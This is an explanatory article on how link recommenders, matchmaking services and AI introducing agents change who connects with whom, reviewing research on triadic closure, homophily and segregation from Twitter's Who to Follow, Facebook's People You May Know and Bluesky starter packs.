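# How AI recommenders, matchmakers and introducing agents change who meets whom

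## How software introduces people to one another

Social platforms suggest people for their users to connect with. Facebook calls its version "People You May Know", X (formerly Twitter) calls its version "Who to Follow", and Instagram and LinkedIn have their own. Dating and recruitment services match people with partners and employers, and AI agents have begun to look for suitable contacts for people and arrange introductions. *WTF*, a 2013 paper by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, the engineers behind Twitter's service, reports that it created millions of new connections a day. Researchers ask which connections such software adds that people would not have made anyway, and how these change the wider pattern of who knows whom. Misuse is also a concern, since a tool that can find a patient with a rare disease the only other patient in the region could presumably find an accomplice for someone who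 means harm.

### Ties, triangles and groups

In network research, a social network is a set of people and the ties between them. A tie is a recorded connection, such as a friendship on Facebook, a follow on X or a professional contact on LinkedIn. Both people must agree to a Facebook friendship, but a follow needs only one person's consent, and the person followed may never notice. Gupta and colleagues therefore preferred to call Twitter's network an "interest graph" ("graph" is the mathematical term for a network), since most people followed an account for what it posted, whether or not they knew its owner.

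Suppose Maya is friends with Ben and Carl, who have never met. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) calls this open shape a "wedge". If Ben and Carl meet at Maya's party and become friends, the wedge closes into a triangle. This is an example of triadic closure, the tendency of two people who share a contact to form a tie more often than two people who don't.

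Clustering measures how far the process has gone around one person, as the share of that person's pairs of contacts who have a tie to each other. Suppose Maya has four friends, Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina, who make six pairs. Ana knows Ben and Carl knows Dina, so Maya's clustering is 2/6, or 1/3. If Facebook then suggests Carl to Ben and they become friends, Maya's clustering rises to 3/6, or 1/2, although she did nothing. Ben's clustering was 1, because his only friends were Maya and Ana, who know each other. Adding Carl gives him three pairs of friends, and since Ana and Carl have no tie, his clustering falls to 2/3. A single clustering figure for a whole platform averages over such rises and falls.

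Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other. Abebe and colleagues define it by sorting people into types, by age, religion or occupation, and comparing *p*, the chance that two people of the same type have a tie, with *q*, the chance that two people of different types do. There is homophily when *p* is larger than *q*. If two pupils from the same year of a school are friends with probability 1/10, and two from different years with probability 1/50, friendship there is strongly homophilous by year. The definition applies whether the pupils prefer their own year or just never share a classroom with anyone else.

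The two tendencies are hard to tell apart after the fact, and Peixoto (2021) explains why in *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks*. Similar people who seek each other out form triangles, but friends of friends who keep meeting also form dense groups, even where nobody cares about similarity, so one snapshot of a network shows the same triangles either way. Peixoto's method can separate the two from a single snapshot, but only by assuming that a first layer of ties forms according to group membership and that later layers connect people who share a contact. It then looks for the simplest explanation of each tie. Similarly, a tight cluster of like-minded people is not enough to show that a recommender caused it, because other processes can produce the same cluster.

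Segregation is the degree to which ties run within groups rather than between them. Abebe and colleagues measure it by the share of ties that cross between groups, and a smaller share means more segregation. If two groups have 20 ties in total and 4 of them cross, the share is 20%. Adding one tie within a group lowers it to 4/21, about 19%, while adding one between the groups raises it to 5/21, about 24%. Group sizes matter when interpreting the share. With 95 people in one group and 5 in the other, fewer than a tenth of ties would cross even if everyone chose friends at random.

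Ties also vary in strength. A weak tie is one with little interaction or few shared contacts, such as a former colleague or someone from an evening class. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their combined acquaintances who know them both. If everyone passes a rumour only to close friends, many people hear it two or three times, because close friends have friends in common, and it dies out near where it started. A weak tie carries it to a new group. Granovetter therefore argued that removing the average weak tie would damage transmission more than removing the average strong one. If Maya's old colleague Omar is her circle's only contact in another city, Ana and Ben can learn what his circle knows about jobs there only through him.

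### Inside a link recommender

A link recommender suggests people to connect with. Twitter launched one in 2010 as "Suggestions for You", which drew on the accounts a user followed and the accounts those accounts followed. The user could click "follow" or "hide". This is friend-of-friend recommendation, which deliberately uses triadic closure by finding wedges (two unconnected people with a shared contact) and suggesting the missing link.

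The software first gathers candidates. Twitter had 200 million users in early 2013, which makes about 40 quadrillion possible follows, too many to score. Its engineers loaded a daily snapshot of all the follows into the memory of a single server (with identical copies on others) and ran random walks on it. Starting from one user, the program picks a followed account at random, then an account which that one follows, and so on, occasionally jumping back to the start. It counts how often it visits each account, and the 500 or so with the highest counts form what the engineers called the user's "circle of trust".

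The program then puts the circle of trust on one side and every account its members follow on the other, and passes scores back and forth along the follows. A followed account scores well when high-scoring members of the circle follow it, and a member of the circle scores well by following high-scoring accounts. The followed accounts with the highest scores become the list of suggestions. The highest-scoring members of the circle are people who resemble the user, and Twitter suggested some of them too, on the principle of homophily, which Gupta and colleagues cite. Another method picked the accounts followed by the largest number of people the user followed. A third looked for people who already followed the user and were also followed by someone the user followed. The standard production system combined about 20 such methods.

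Each run produced about 100 suggestions per user, and the site displayed a few at a time. New users were harder to serve because the walk had no links to follow from someone who follows nobody. Twitter moved them to the front of the queue and built separate real-time methods for them.

The user then chose, and the software recorded which accounts it had shown, at what position in the list, on which screen and by which method. Dividing follows by showings gave a follow-through rate, so 15 follows from 1,000 showings would be 1.5%. Gupta and colleagues distrusted this rate as a measure of quality, because some follows matter far more to a user than others, so they also measured how much the user engaged with the new account afterwards. They also tested methods offline, by running them on a snapshot from perhaps a month earlier and checking which of the suggested ties had since appeared. This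 is quick, but it rewards a method for predicting ties that would have formed anyway. An added tie, one that would not have formed without the suggestion, can be detected only by a live comparison between users who saw a suggestion and users who did not, which Twitter also ran.

By 2013 the engineers were already building a replacement with two stages. The first gathered a wide and varied set of candidates, and the second used a trained statistical model to rescore them, drawing on retweets, mentions and profile details as well as follows. Platforms today describe a similar arrangement. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, updated in December 2024, the software gathers profiles such as friends of friends and fellow members of groups, ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with them, and filters out profiles that may break Facebook's rules. Its models predict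 both whether the user will send a request and whether the other person will accept. The signals include the ratio of mutual friends to all friends, how many requests the other person has left pending, and whether that person has uploaded the user's contact details. X's *Account Recommendations* lists address books, location, likes and profile views among the signals X uses to find candidates, which it ranks by the chance that the user will follow and then engage. Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, updated in March 2025, also lists the number of mutual friends among the main signals.

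*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public explanations from Meta, X and LinkedIn commonly name shared connections and common interests, which correspond closely to triadic closure and homophily. It is harder to tell how much each one counts. Meta's explanations list signals without their weights, so an outsider can't work out whether Ben saw Carl's name because of Maya or because he and Carl behave alike on the site.

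Once Ben and Carl become friends, Ana and Carl have two friends in common, Maya and Ben, instead of one. Ben and Dina also go from one mutual friend to two, so software that counts mutual friends will rank both pairs higher than before. If Carl has friends outside Maya's circle, Ben is now a friend of a friend to all of them. Peixoto builds this into his model as successive generations of closure, in which the ties formed in one generation create wedges that the next can close.

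Records of past choices also affect later suggestions, which creates a second feedback loop. X decides how many candidates to take from each source partly by how well that source has done before. On Instagram, unfollowing an account makes the software less likely to suggest similar ones. If the software never offers a certain kind of tie, it collects no evidence in favour of offering it.

### Four kinds of introducer

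Link recommenders have data on the existing network and on what people do on the platform. They only select a few names to display and put them in order, and the user makes the approach.

Some recommenders suggest groups rather than individuals. Facebook's looks for groups that a user's friends have joined, or that relate to topics the user has recently engaged with. According to Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, the software then drops groups that break the rules or have few members, and scores the rest on things like size, how often people join and how similar the members are to the user. New groups therefore have to find their first members some other way. Joining a group doesn't create friendships by itself, but it puts a person among many strangers in one click, and People You May Know can then suggest fellow members as friends.

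Matchmaking services, especially dating apps, have data on what each side says it is looking for, which the first two mostly have to infer. Many also follow a rule of double consent, introducing two people only after both have agreed. Facebook friendship needs two consents as well, but the request is itself a form of contact and reaches the second person before they have agreed to anything. Under double consent, a good suggestion depends on how likely each person is to say yes. Suppose Ana would say yes to one man with probability 50%, and he would say yes to her with probability 4%. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of a match is 2%. With another man, both probabilities are 20%, so the chance is 4%. Software that considered only Ana's wishes would rank the first man higher, even though the second is more likely to result in a match.

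Introducing agents, the newest kind, are AI agents that learn what a person wants, search for suitable others and arrange contact. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 set of designs from the research organisation Forethought, describes one version called "background networking". A person gives the agent access to their social media posts, email and chatbot history, and the agent uses these to build a private profile of what the person wants, asking questions where it is unsure. It then searches a registry of other people's wants and offers, which reveals only enough about each person to show whether a match is worth pursuing. When it finds a promising match, it notifies the people concerned or takes the first steps itself. This is a design, though Forethought judges that current systems can already support a basic form of it.

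An agent of this kind has far more information about its user than a link recommender does, and it makes more decisions, including whom to look for, whom to rule out and perhaps when to write. It can also work without a shared contact. Friend-of-friend suggestions will never connect two people at opposite ends of a country who have no friend or group in common, however well they would suit each other. An agent that compares descriptions of what people want could find them on the first search.

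### Why suggesting people differs from ranking posts

Much of the public argument about social media algorithms concerns the software that orders posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* arranges posts from people, Pages and groups that a user has already chosen to connect with. If it puts Ana's holiday photographs above Dina's news article in Maya's feed, Maya still has the same friends, and a different ordering the next day can undo the effect.

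An accepted suggestion stays in place until someone removes it. On X, following an account brings its posts into the follower's timeline and lets its owner send the follower direct messages. An accepted suggestion also affects people who never saw it, such as Maya, whose friends now know each other better. Researchers have measured how Who to Follow changed Twitter's network, which they could not do in the same way for a system that only reorders posts.

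Ranking posts and recommending links overlap. A reader may follow the author of a post that the ranking favours, and X uses reposts, post clicks and profile views when choosing whom to suggest. A friendship may slowly fade if one friend's posts never surface, even though the tie remains on record. Ranking changes networks through what people happen to do after reading, whereas a link recommender directly proposes a new tie, which takes one click to create, or two where both sides must agree.

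## Which ties a recommender adds, and who receives them

Whether a new friendship is an added tie depends on what would have happened without the recommendation or introduction. Suppose Facebook suggests Carl to Ben and they become friends. If they would never have met otherwise, the friendship is an added tie. If they would have become friends at Maya's party a month later, Facebook only brought the friendship forward, so there is an added tie after one week but not after two months. Every estimate of added ties therefore applies to a particular period, which in most of the evidence is a few weeks.

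### Counting added ties

Clicks on the "follow" button beside a suggestion are the easiest thing to count, but Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, point out that they can overstate or understate the number of ties a recommender adds. If Twitter suggests a singer to 1,000 users and 40 of them click, but 15 of the 40 would have looked the singer up anyway, those clicks represent only 25 added ties. Another 10 users may ignore the button, remember the name, and follow the singer a few days later from a retweet they would otherwise have scrolled past. The true number of added ties is then 35, which nobody could work out from the click log because it doesn't record who would have followed anyway or who followed later because of the suggestion.

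Twitter launched its "Who to Follow" recommendations on 30 July 2010 and extended them to all users over about a week. Su and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment, meaning a sudden change that researchers did not arrange and whose timing was largely unrelated to other influences on following. They counted all new follows, whether or not they came from a recommendation, in the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks after the rollout. The daily average rose 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million. The increase remained after they allowed for growth in the number of users and for the day of the week, and Twitter released no other major product at the time.

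Facebook's launch of People You May Know on 26 March 2008 produced a bigger jump. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, studied it from outside the company, using friendships that another team had collected from visible profiles in Facebook's New Orleans network. They fitted separate trends to the days before and after the launch and took the gap between them at the launch date as the effect. The number of new friendships a day nearly doubled, and the number of triangles that each new friendship completed rose by 63%. However, the data cover only an estimated 52% of the network's users, and 41% of the records have no date. The estimate also relies on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued without the launch.

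Some of Facebook's jump came from a backlog. Malik and Pfeffer cite a 2014 analysis of the same data by Zignani and colleagues, who measured how long both people in each pair had been on the site before they became friends. About 60% of the increase came from pairs with a delay of more than six months, and 20% from pairs with a delay of more than a year. These were presumably people like old classmates who hadn't found each other on the site. They are good candidates for added ties, since months had passed without the tie forming. But a backlog runs out, so a jump in the weeks after a launch is a poor guide to how many ties the same feature adds five years later.

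Su and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own figures. They say some of the extra follows would probably have happened later without any suggestion, and people who joined Twitter in later years may have responded differently. They doubt anyone could estimate the long-run effect accurately, because Twitter changed so much. They also find it hard to define what Twitter would have been like without a recommender, since people might have turned to published lists of accounts worth following.

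### Who gained followers on Twitter

Su and colleagues grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch, then compared how many followers each group gained in the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks after. Every group gained followers faster after the launch. The increase was about 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with more than 100,000. At those rates, a shop that had been gaining 20 followers a day would gain 23, and a celebrity who had been gaining 1,000 would gain 1,500.

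The mix of new follows also shifted. The changes look small because most follows after the launch would have happened anyway. Combining the shares with the daily totals gives a rough estimate of the mix among the extra 1.8 million follows a day.

| Share of new follows that... | Before the launch | After the launch | Implied for the extra follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers | 25% | 29% | about 46% |
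| the other person eventually returned | 38% | 36% | about 27% |
| closed at least one triangle | 72% | 75% | about 88% |

The last column is calculated from published figures that Su and colleagues rounded to whole percentages, and it assumes that the follows people would have made anyway kept their old mix, so it could easily be out by several points. Still, it is clear enough that an added follow was more likely than an ordinary one to go to a well-known account that never followed back, and that it nearly always went to someone the user's existing contacts already knew. The median new follow closed 7 triangles, up from 5, which fits a method that selects for candidates with many shared contacts.

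### Why the popular gain more

Su and colleagues proved that a simple friend-of-friend method doesn't suggest famous accounts more often than their fame warrants. In their model, the software follows a random walk along the follows, as Twitter's did, but stops after two steps and suggests the account it has reached.

The model also needs a network. They used one in which each account has a fixed number of followers and a fixed number of accounts it follows, but who follows whom is random. One can picture every follow as a loose thread hanging from the follower, and every account as having one socket for each of its followers. Someone then plugs the threads into the sockets at random. In such a network, the chance that a suggestion to user *i* turns out to be account *j* is

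(*d*ⱼ / *E*) × (1 − *ε*ᵢ)

where *d*ⱼ is the number of followers *j* has and *E* is the number of follows in the whole network. The correction *ε*ᵢ equals the number of *i*'s followers divided by the number of accounts *i* follows, divided again by *E* − 1. It accounts for walks that go back to where they started, and in a large network it is almost always negligible. (For a user with 300 followers who follows 100 accounts, in a network of a billion follows, it is three billionths.) The result makes sense because the walk's second step follows a random thread to a random socket, and *j* owns *d*ⱼ of the *E* sockets.

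Suppose a network has a million users who each follow 50 accounts, and each user receives one suggestion. If the recommender suggests accounts in proportion to their follower counts, an account can expect one suggestion for every 50 followers. An account with 100 followers can expect to appear in 2 suggestions, and an account with 10,000 followers can expect to appear in 200.

Suggestions would speed up all accounts equally if accounts also grew in proportion to their size without them, but larger accounts grow more slowly in percentage terms. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers were growing by about 0.3% a day, and accounts with more than a million by about 0.1%. Su and colleagues suggest that one reason is audience overlap, which leaves popular accounts with relatively few new people within reach. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million different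 people following those followers, or 1,000 per follower, while an account with a million followers had about 10 million, or 10 per follower.

Suppose that, without suggestions, a small account with 1,000 followers grows by 0.3% a day and a large one with 100,000 grows by 0.1%. The small account gains 3 followers a day and the large one 100, so 100 times the followers brings only about 33 times the growth. Suggestions add the same percentage to both, say 0.05% a day. That gives the small account another 0.5 followers a day, a 17% increase in its growth, and the large one another 50, a 50% increase. These numbers are illustrative (the 0.05% comes from an example in the paper, not a measurement), but the increases are close to the 15% and 50% observed on Twitter.

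Su and colleagues also prove the general case. Suppose an account with *x* followers grows by *g*(*x*) unaided, and suggestions add *c* × *x*. Suggestions then multiply its growth by 1 + *c* × *x*/*g*(*x*). If *g* is concave, meaning that each extra follower adds less to growth than the one before, then *x*/*g*(*x*) rises with *x*, so accounts with more followers get a larger relative boost.

Twitter no longer had its suggestion logs from 2010, so Su and colleagues checked the theorem against one week of logs from October 2015. The number of suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two across accounts with anywhere from a handful of followers to more than 10 million. The biggest accounts were suggested less often per follower, probably because Twitter had by then adjusted its method to favour variety. But users clicked "follow" on suggestions of the most popular accounts at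 more than three times the average rate, perhaps because they recognised the names or because the software made better suggestions where it had more data.

That last finding complicates any remedy. A platform could suggest popular accounts less, to match the pattern of unaided growth, but some of the imbalance comes from what users choose when they see the list. Su and colleagues note that people may like following popular accounts, and that growth without a recommender isn't necessarily ideal.

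Evidence from other platforms is mixed. At IBM, Daly and colleagues (2010) divided the users of an internal social network into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from a single method. The friend-of-friend method favoured popular users there too. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, cite a 2017 comparison of Flickr and Tumblr by Aiello and Barbieri, in which suggested ties were more diverse and less tilted towards popular users than the ties people formed by themselves. Like counting clicks, this method ignores the fact that some of the suggested ties would have formed anyway. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every recommender behaves like Twitter's.

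### Lists that people make by hand

Su and colleagues suspected that without a recommender, published lists might have favoured famous accounts even more strongly. Bluesky, a platform much like Twitter, has since provided something close to a test. In June 2024 it introduced starter packs, lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can put together and others can follow with one click. Users choose the accounts without any help from software.

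Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, downloaded Bluesky's public records up to the end of 2024, which covered 25 million users, 1.55 billion follows and 335,416 starter packs. Bluesky doesn't record when someone uses a pack, so they looked for bursts of follows that matched the contents of one. They estimated that packs produced about 309 million follows, or 20% of the total, and up to 43% of the follows made on a single day. Only about 1.1 million users made these follows, some 280 each on average. At the end of the year, 94% of the follows were still in place.

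The 20% is a click count, though, so it may overstate or understate the packs' effect. Many newcomers were leaving X and would have looked up some of the same journalists and scientists by hand. The count also leaves out anyone who picked a few accounts from a pack one at a time.

The top fifth of packs accounted for 97% of the follows, and the most successful pack, a list of "pro-democracy accounts", produced 7 million. Accounts that appeared in many packs were already more popular than others before packs existed, and the gap widened afterwards. To estimate the effect of being in a pack, Balduf and colleagues paired accounts that had entered a pack with accounts that had not, matching them on followers, age, posts, likes and a few other measures. In the first week the pack members gained 39% more new followers than their counterparts, and by the fourth week 85% more.

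The pairs probably differed in a way that the matching missed. People tend to list accounts that are already getting attention, and the matching used totals to date but not how quickly an account had been growing in the days before. A well-known reporter who has just arrived would gain followers fast with or without a pack. Balduf and colleagues calculated that the conclusion that packs help would hold even if a hidden factor made one account in a pair three times as likely as the other to enter a pack. That makes it hard to believe that packs have no effect, but the 85% could well be too high.

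They also deleted every follow that came from a pack. The average user then followed 50 accounts instead of 62, but the largest connected part of the network (in which a chain of follows links any user to any other) shrank only from 16.61 million users to 16.58 million. They concluded that packs tighten existing communities and build few bridges between them. The measure is too blunt to settle that, because users in a network this dense have many routes to one another. Removing a fifth of the ties would leave nearly everyone connected even if all of those ties had been bridges.

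Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together?*, examined the contents of 2,718 packs that at least five people had used to join. Nearly every pack included its own creator. In all 17 topics they studied, the creator's posts resembled those of the pack's members more than those of other accounts on the same topic. Members were also more likely than other same-topic accounts to share the creator's gender, and the gap was significant in every topic but one. Members followed one another back more often than they followed back outsiders. The follow data come from a single collection in April 2026, so they don't show whether the members already knew each other or met through the pack.

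Even so, packs seem to leave many ties unformed. Adleyba and Varol measured what share of a pack people followed if they followed at least five of its members. In the median pack, it was about 21%. At that rate, someone would follow about six of the climate scientists on a list of 30 and not the other 24, although the list's creator thinks they belong together. Adleyba and Varol propose that Bluesky suggest packs to such people.

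In the posts that Balduf and colleagues read, users complained that someone had put them on a list without asking, and that the sudden increase in followers disrupted their usual conversations. Some list creators asked for money in exchange for a place.

### What a mutual contact adds

Twitter's suggestions often named a contact the user shared with the suggested account. It isn't obvious whether this makes people more likely to connect. Friends of friends might connect only because they like the same things and keep running into each other, in which case naming the shared friend would make no difference.

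Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, in *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025), tested this on X with bot accounts that they controlled and made to look human. A bot followed an ordinary user, here called Ben, who followed it back. The researchers then looked for someone, here called Carl, who followed Ben but had no connection to the bot. The bot followed Carl, and they recorded whether Carl followed it back. For some of the Carls, chosen at random, the tie between Ben and the bot was still in place, and anyone viewing the bot's profile could see that Ben followed it. For the others, the bot had already broken the tie by blocking and then unblocking Ben, so his name no longer appeared among its followers.

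The visible mutual contact raised the rate of following back by 35%. If 20 in 100 people would have followed back without it, 27 would do so with it. In further control groups, a different bot with no tie to Ben followed Carl, and comparing the groups allowed the researchers to attribute the effect to the visible mutual contact. The effect was larger when Carl had interacted more with Ben, which fits the old idea that triangles close most readily around strong ties.

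Mosleh and colleagues stress that the increase is much smaller than the rate at which triangles close in existing networks would suggest. Much of the clustering in those networks must come from shared interests and repeated meetings, the processes that Peixoto's method tries to separate. For a link recommender, this means the line "Followed by Ben" probably adds some ties by itself, beyond the effect of whom the software suggests. The 35% may not carry over exactly, because Carl was responding to a stranger who had already followed him, which is a stronger prompt than a name in a list, and following back on X takes one click. Accepting a friend on Facebook reveals more of one's life, so a mutual friend might matter more there, or people might be warier.

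### How far suggestions shape a person's network

Social media companies want new users to come back, and several earlier studies had found that people were more likely to join or stay when their contacts came from separate circles. By that reasoning, two colleagues and two college friends would attract a person more than four college friends would. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial that Twitter ran in 2016 to test this idea. The trial also shows how much the choice of suggestions affects the network a person ends up with.

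The trial drew on a random sample of 4.2 million people who joined Twitter that year. While signing up, each of them saw a page of suggested accounts, drawn mostly from their phone and email contacts and those people's friends. The researchers grouped the candidate accounts into clusters by how much their followers overlapped. They gave some users 20 suggestions from the largest cluster, some 10 from each of the two largest, and some 7, 7 and 6 from the three largest. A fourth group saw Twitter's usual list. Making all three kinds of list required at least 20 candidates in one cluster, 10 in a second and 7 in a third, and only about 500,000 users had that many.

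Users with few known contacts on Twitter generally fell short, because most of the candidates the software found for them belonged to one large cluster. This is a weakness of the friend-of-friend method more than of the trial, since the method can suggest few people to someone with one circle of acquaintances beyond those in that circle.

About 2% of eligible users followed all 20 suggestions and nobody else. In this group, the average similarity between the accounts a user followed was 0.084 for those who got the one-cluster list and 0.051 for those who got the three-cluster list, and the gap persisted over time. But among users who ended up following 30 accounts, network diversity hardly varied with the list they had seen, because they had mixed the suggestions with accounts of their own choosing.

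Among those who followed all 20, the three groups also had about the same retention, and they posted and liked about as much in their first month. Users counted as retained if they visited Twitter at least once between 90 and 120 days after joining. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in retention between the least and the most varied lists ran from −0.04 to 0.07, where 1 is the overall rate for such users, so an effect of a few percent remains possible. Among ordinary users, more diverse networks did go with higher retention, as the earlier studies had found. The people who stay seem to be the kind who build varied networks anyway.

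The result calls for caution because people who accept every suggestion are unusual, and there were only around 10,000 of them across all four groups. The lists might also have attracted different sorts of people to the "follow all" button, although about the same share of each group clicked it and the groups looked alike in country, language and device. With those caveats, the result gave Twitter no reason to expect varied suggestions to improve retention or measurably reduce it. The case for variety therefore has to rest on what varied ties do for the people who have them, which LinkedIn studied in its experiments on finding jobs.

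### What happens over time

A platform cannot replay its history without recommendations, so several researchers have turned to simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms (2025)*, for instance, describes running the same starting conditions with and without recommendations and comparing the resulting networks. The results of such simulations depend on their assumptions about how people behave.

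Zhang and colleagues simulated a network that began with 100 people in two equal groups. At each step, 5 newcomers arrived, met some strangers, and then met some friends of the people they had just connected with. These ties were the network's natural growth. During a chosen period, the software also suggested a contact at each step to everyone, including newcomers, and people accepted half of the suggestions. In the friend-of-friend version, the software picked at random from the contacts of a person's contacts.

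These suggestions first made the number of ties per person more equal, then less equal. The early effect seems to be the opposite of what happened at Twitter, perhaps because the set-ups differ. In the simulation, every tie is mutual and everyone receives the same number of suggestions, so an isolated person gains about as many ties by accepting them as a popular one. On Twitter, celebrities gain followers without doing anything, and users accept suggestions to follow them far more often than other suggestions, whereas the simulated people accept everyone at the same rate.

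The later rise was steepest after Zhang and colleagues switched the suggestions off. People who were in the network while the feature was running had built up many ties, but newcomers got no suggestions. As more newcomers arrived, the well-connected became a shrinking minority. The rise was much weaker in a variant where each new tie replaced an old one, so its size depends on whether people keep their old contacts when they add new ones.

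Some effects also outlast the suggestions because added ties lead to further ties. Suppose the software introduces Ben to Carl, and Fay later joins the network, gets to know Ben, and becomes friends with Carl through him. The software never suggested Carl to Fay, and Facebook might have removed the feature by then, but she would have had no route to him without the earlier suggestion. Zhang and colleagues call such ties mediated. In their simulation, the longer suggestions had been running, the larger the share of mediated ties among newcomers' friend-of-friend ties. That share stayed level after the suggestions stopped. When the researchers prevented newcomers from meeting people through the software's ties, the network returned more quickly to the state it would have reached without suggestions. Fay and Carl's friendship is an added tie in the sense that it would not have formed without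 a recommendation, though this depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Counting clicks or comparing the few weeks around a launch will miss it.

The simulation can also be used to check the usual ways of measuring a recommender's effects, because the true effects are known. A before-and-after comparison attributes to the software any change that was happening anyway. In the simulated network, clustering fell as the network grew, with or without suggestions. Comparing the start of the friend-of-friend period with a much later date made the effect on clustering look about twice as large as it was. When the software instead suggested people with similar characteristics, the same comparison showed a fall in clustering even though the suggestions had raised it. The Twitter launch study is less exposed to this problem because a network of that size drifts little in eight weeks, but a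 comparison across several years would be unreliable.

Randomized tests, in which some users see suggestions and others don't, avoid that problem, but suggestions can also affect the users who don't see them. If Ben sees suggestions and Carl doesn't, and Ben accepts a suggestion to connect with Carl, both gain a friend. Comparing Ben's group with Carl's then shows no effect, although the software has added a tie. The 2016 Twitter trial largely avoids this spillover because it measured whether each new user came back, and few of them changed their networks much. Spillover matters a good deal when measuring the shape of a whole network. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, estimates corrected for spillover still greatly understated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering, and most got worse the longer the simulation ran.

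## Clustering, segregation and polarization

Clustering, segregation and polarization (the spread of opinions in a population) can each rise without the others. Most of the follows that Who to Follow added closed triangles, and critics often conclude from this that link recommenders split people into hostile camps, which conflates the three.

### Six people at a round table

Six people sit at a round table in the order Ines, Jon, Kim, Leo, Rosa and Nils, and each is friends only with the two people in the neighbouring seats. The first three support one party and the last three support another. Two of the six friendships, Kim–Leo and Nils–Ines, are between supporters of different parties (33%). Nobody's two friends are friends with each other, so everyone's clustering is 0.

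Friend-of-friend software could suggest Kim to Ines, since both know Jon. If Ines and Kim become friends, Jon's clustering rises to 1, theirs rises to 1/3, and the average for the table goes from 0 to 0.28. Segregation also rises, because only 2 of the 7 ties now cross between the parties (29%). But the software could just as well suggest Leo to Jon, since both know Kim. If they become friends instead, average clustering also rises to 0.28, but segregation falls, because 3 of the 7 ties cross (43%). Four of the six possible friend-of-friend suggestions at this table would link people from different parties.

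Neither friendship changes anyone's opinion. If the first three people score −0.2 on some issue, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other three score 0.2, the standard deviation of their opinions, which Dantas Franco and colleagues use to measure polarization, is 0.2 before and after. After a bitter referendum, the two groups might move to −0.9 and 0.9, and polarization would rise to 0.9 even though no ties had changed.

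Part of the confusion comes from measures that combine ties and opinions. *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance* describes a test with eight communities. The researchers held members' opinions fixed, cut the chance of a tie between communities from 0.85% to 0.03%, and added ties within communities to compensate. Their polarization score rose about fivefold. A rise on such a measure may therefore reflect segregation rather than a change in opinions. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, keep separate scores for how alike a person's own contacts are, how far ties across the whole network join like-minded people, and how far the population's opinions have split. They point out that one score can reach its maximum while another does not.

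### The argument that recommenders divide people

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

- Link recommenders favour people who share contacts with the user.
- People who share contacts with the user mostly belong to the user's own group.
- The ties that recommenders add therefore make the groups more separate.
- Separate groups drift apart in opinion.

Researchers have some evidence from real platforms about which ties recommenders add. Most of what they know about what happens after that comes from models, in which they set rules for how people behave and then prove or simulate the results.

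The claim that recommenders favour shared contacts is well supported by Twitter's launch figures and the platforms' own explanations, although no large platform relies on shared contacts alone. Even methods that don't count shared contacts directly tend to connect accounts that have them. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated five methods on networks of 1,000 accounts. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top suggestion and dropped an existing follow at random. The methods included Twitter's circle of trust, a plain friend-of-friend count, and Node2Vec, which places accounts on a kind of map according to their connections and suggests the nearest. Clustering rose under all five methods, most slowly under Node2Vec.

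### Do the added ties separate groups?

Connecting friends of friends can lower segregation, even though they mostly come from a person's own group. Abebe and colleagues proved that if the chance of a tie depends only on whether two people belong to the same group, closing a randomly chosen wedge (linking two unconnected people who share a friend) lowers segregation whenever there is homophily. The result holds for any number of groups of any relative sizes, provided the groups are large.

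Connecting friends of friends can make a network more mixed, even when most friends of friends belong to the same group. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, in which two members of the same group are friends with probability 1/10 and two members of different groups with probability 1/50. The average person has about 50 friends in their own group and 10 in the other, so 17% of ties cross between groups. A route through a friend has two steps, and either can cross, so about 30% of these routes join people from different groups. If new ties connect the ends of these routes at random, about 30% of them will cross, compared with 17% of existing ties, so the network will become more mixed.

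Whether that is a good result depends on the comparison. A tie between two strangers picked at random would cross group lines 52% of the time, and Abebe and colleagues prove that a random tie always does more for integration than closing a wedge when the network is homophilous and its groups are of equal size. But people seldom befriend strangers at random. Compared with ties formed by people who favour their own group, closing wedges can do more to mix the groups, as long as the network isn't already too homophilous.

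The proof also assumes that every wedge is equally likely to close, but link recommenders rank their suggestions. In the example, two unconnected people from the same group share about five contacts on average, and two from different groups share about two. Software that puts the people with the most shared contacts at the top will therefore nearly always suggest someone from the user's own group. Dantas Franco and colleagues express the strength of the ranking as an exponent. If the software suggests people in proportion to their number of shared contacts, the exponent is 1, which amounts to closing a random wedge. If it uses the square of that number, the exponent is 2, and someone with six shared contacts is four times as likely to appear as someone with three.

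| How the software chooses among people the user has no tie with | Share of suggestions that cross between groups |
|---|---|
| At random | 52% |
| In proportion to shared contacts (exponent 1) | 30% |
| In proportion to their square (exponent 2) | 17% |
| In proportion to their cube (exponent 3) | 10% |
| Always the person with the most shared contacts | under 1% |

These calculations are for one invented network, where 17% of existing ties cross between groups. Suggestions mix the groups when the exponent is below about 2 and separate them when it is higher. The turning point would be different in a real network, and circles that cut across politics, such as workplaces and families, would change the numbers. But the more weight the software gives to the number of shared contacts, the fewer of its suggestions will cross between groups.

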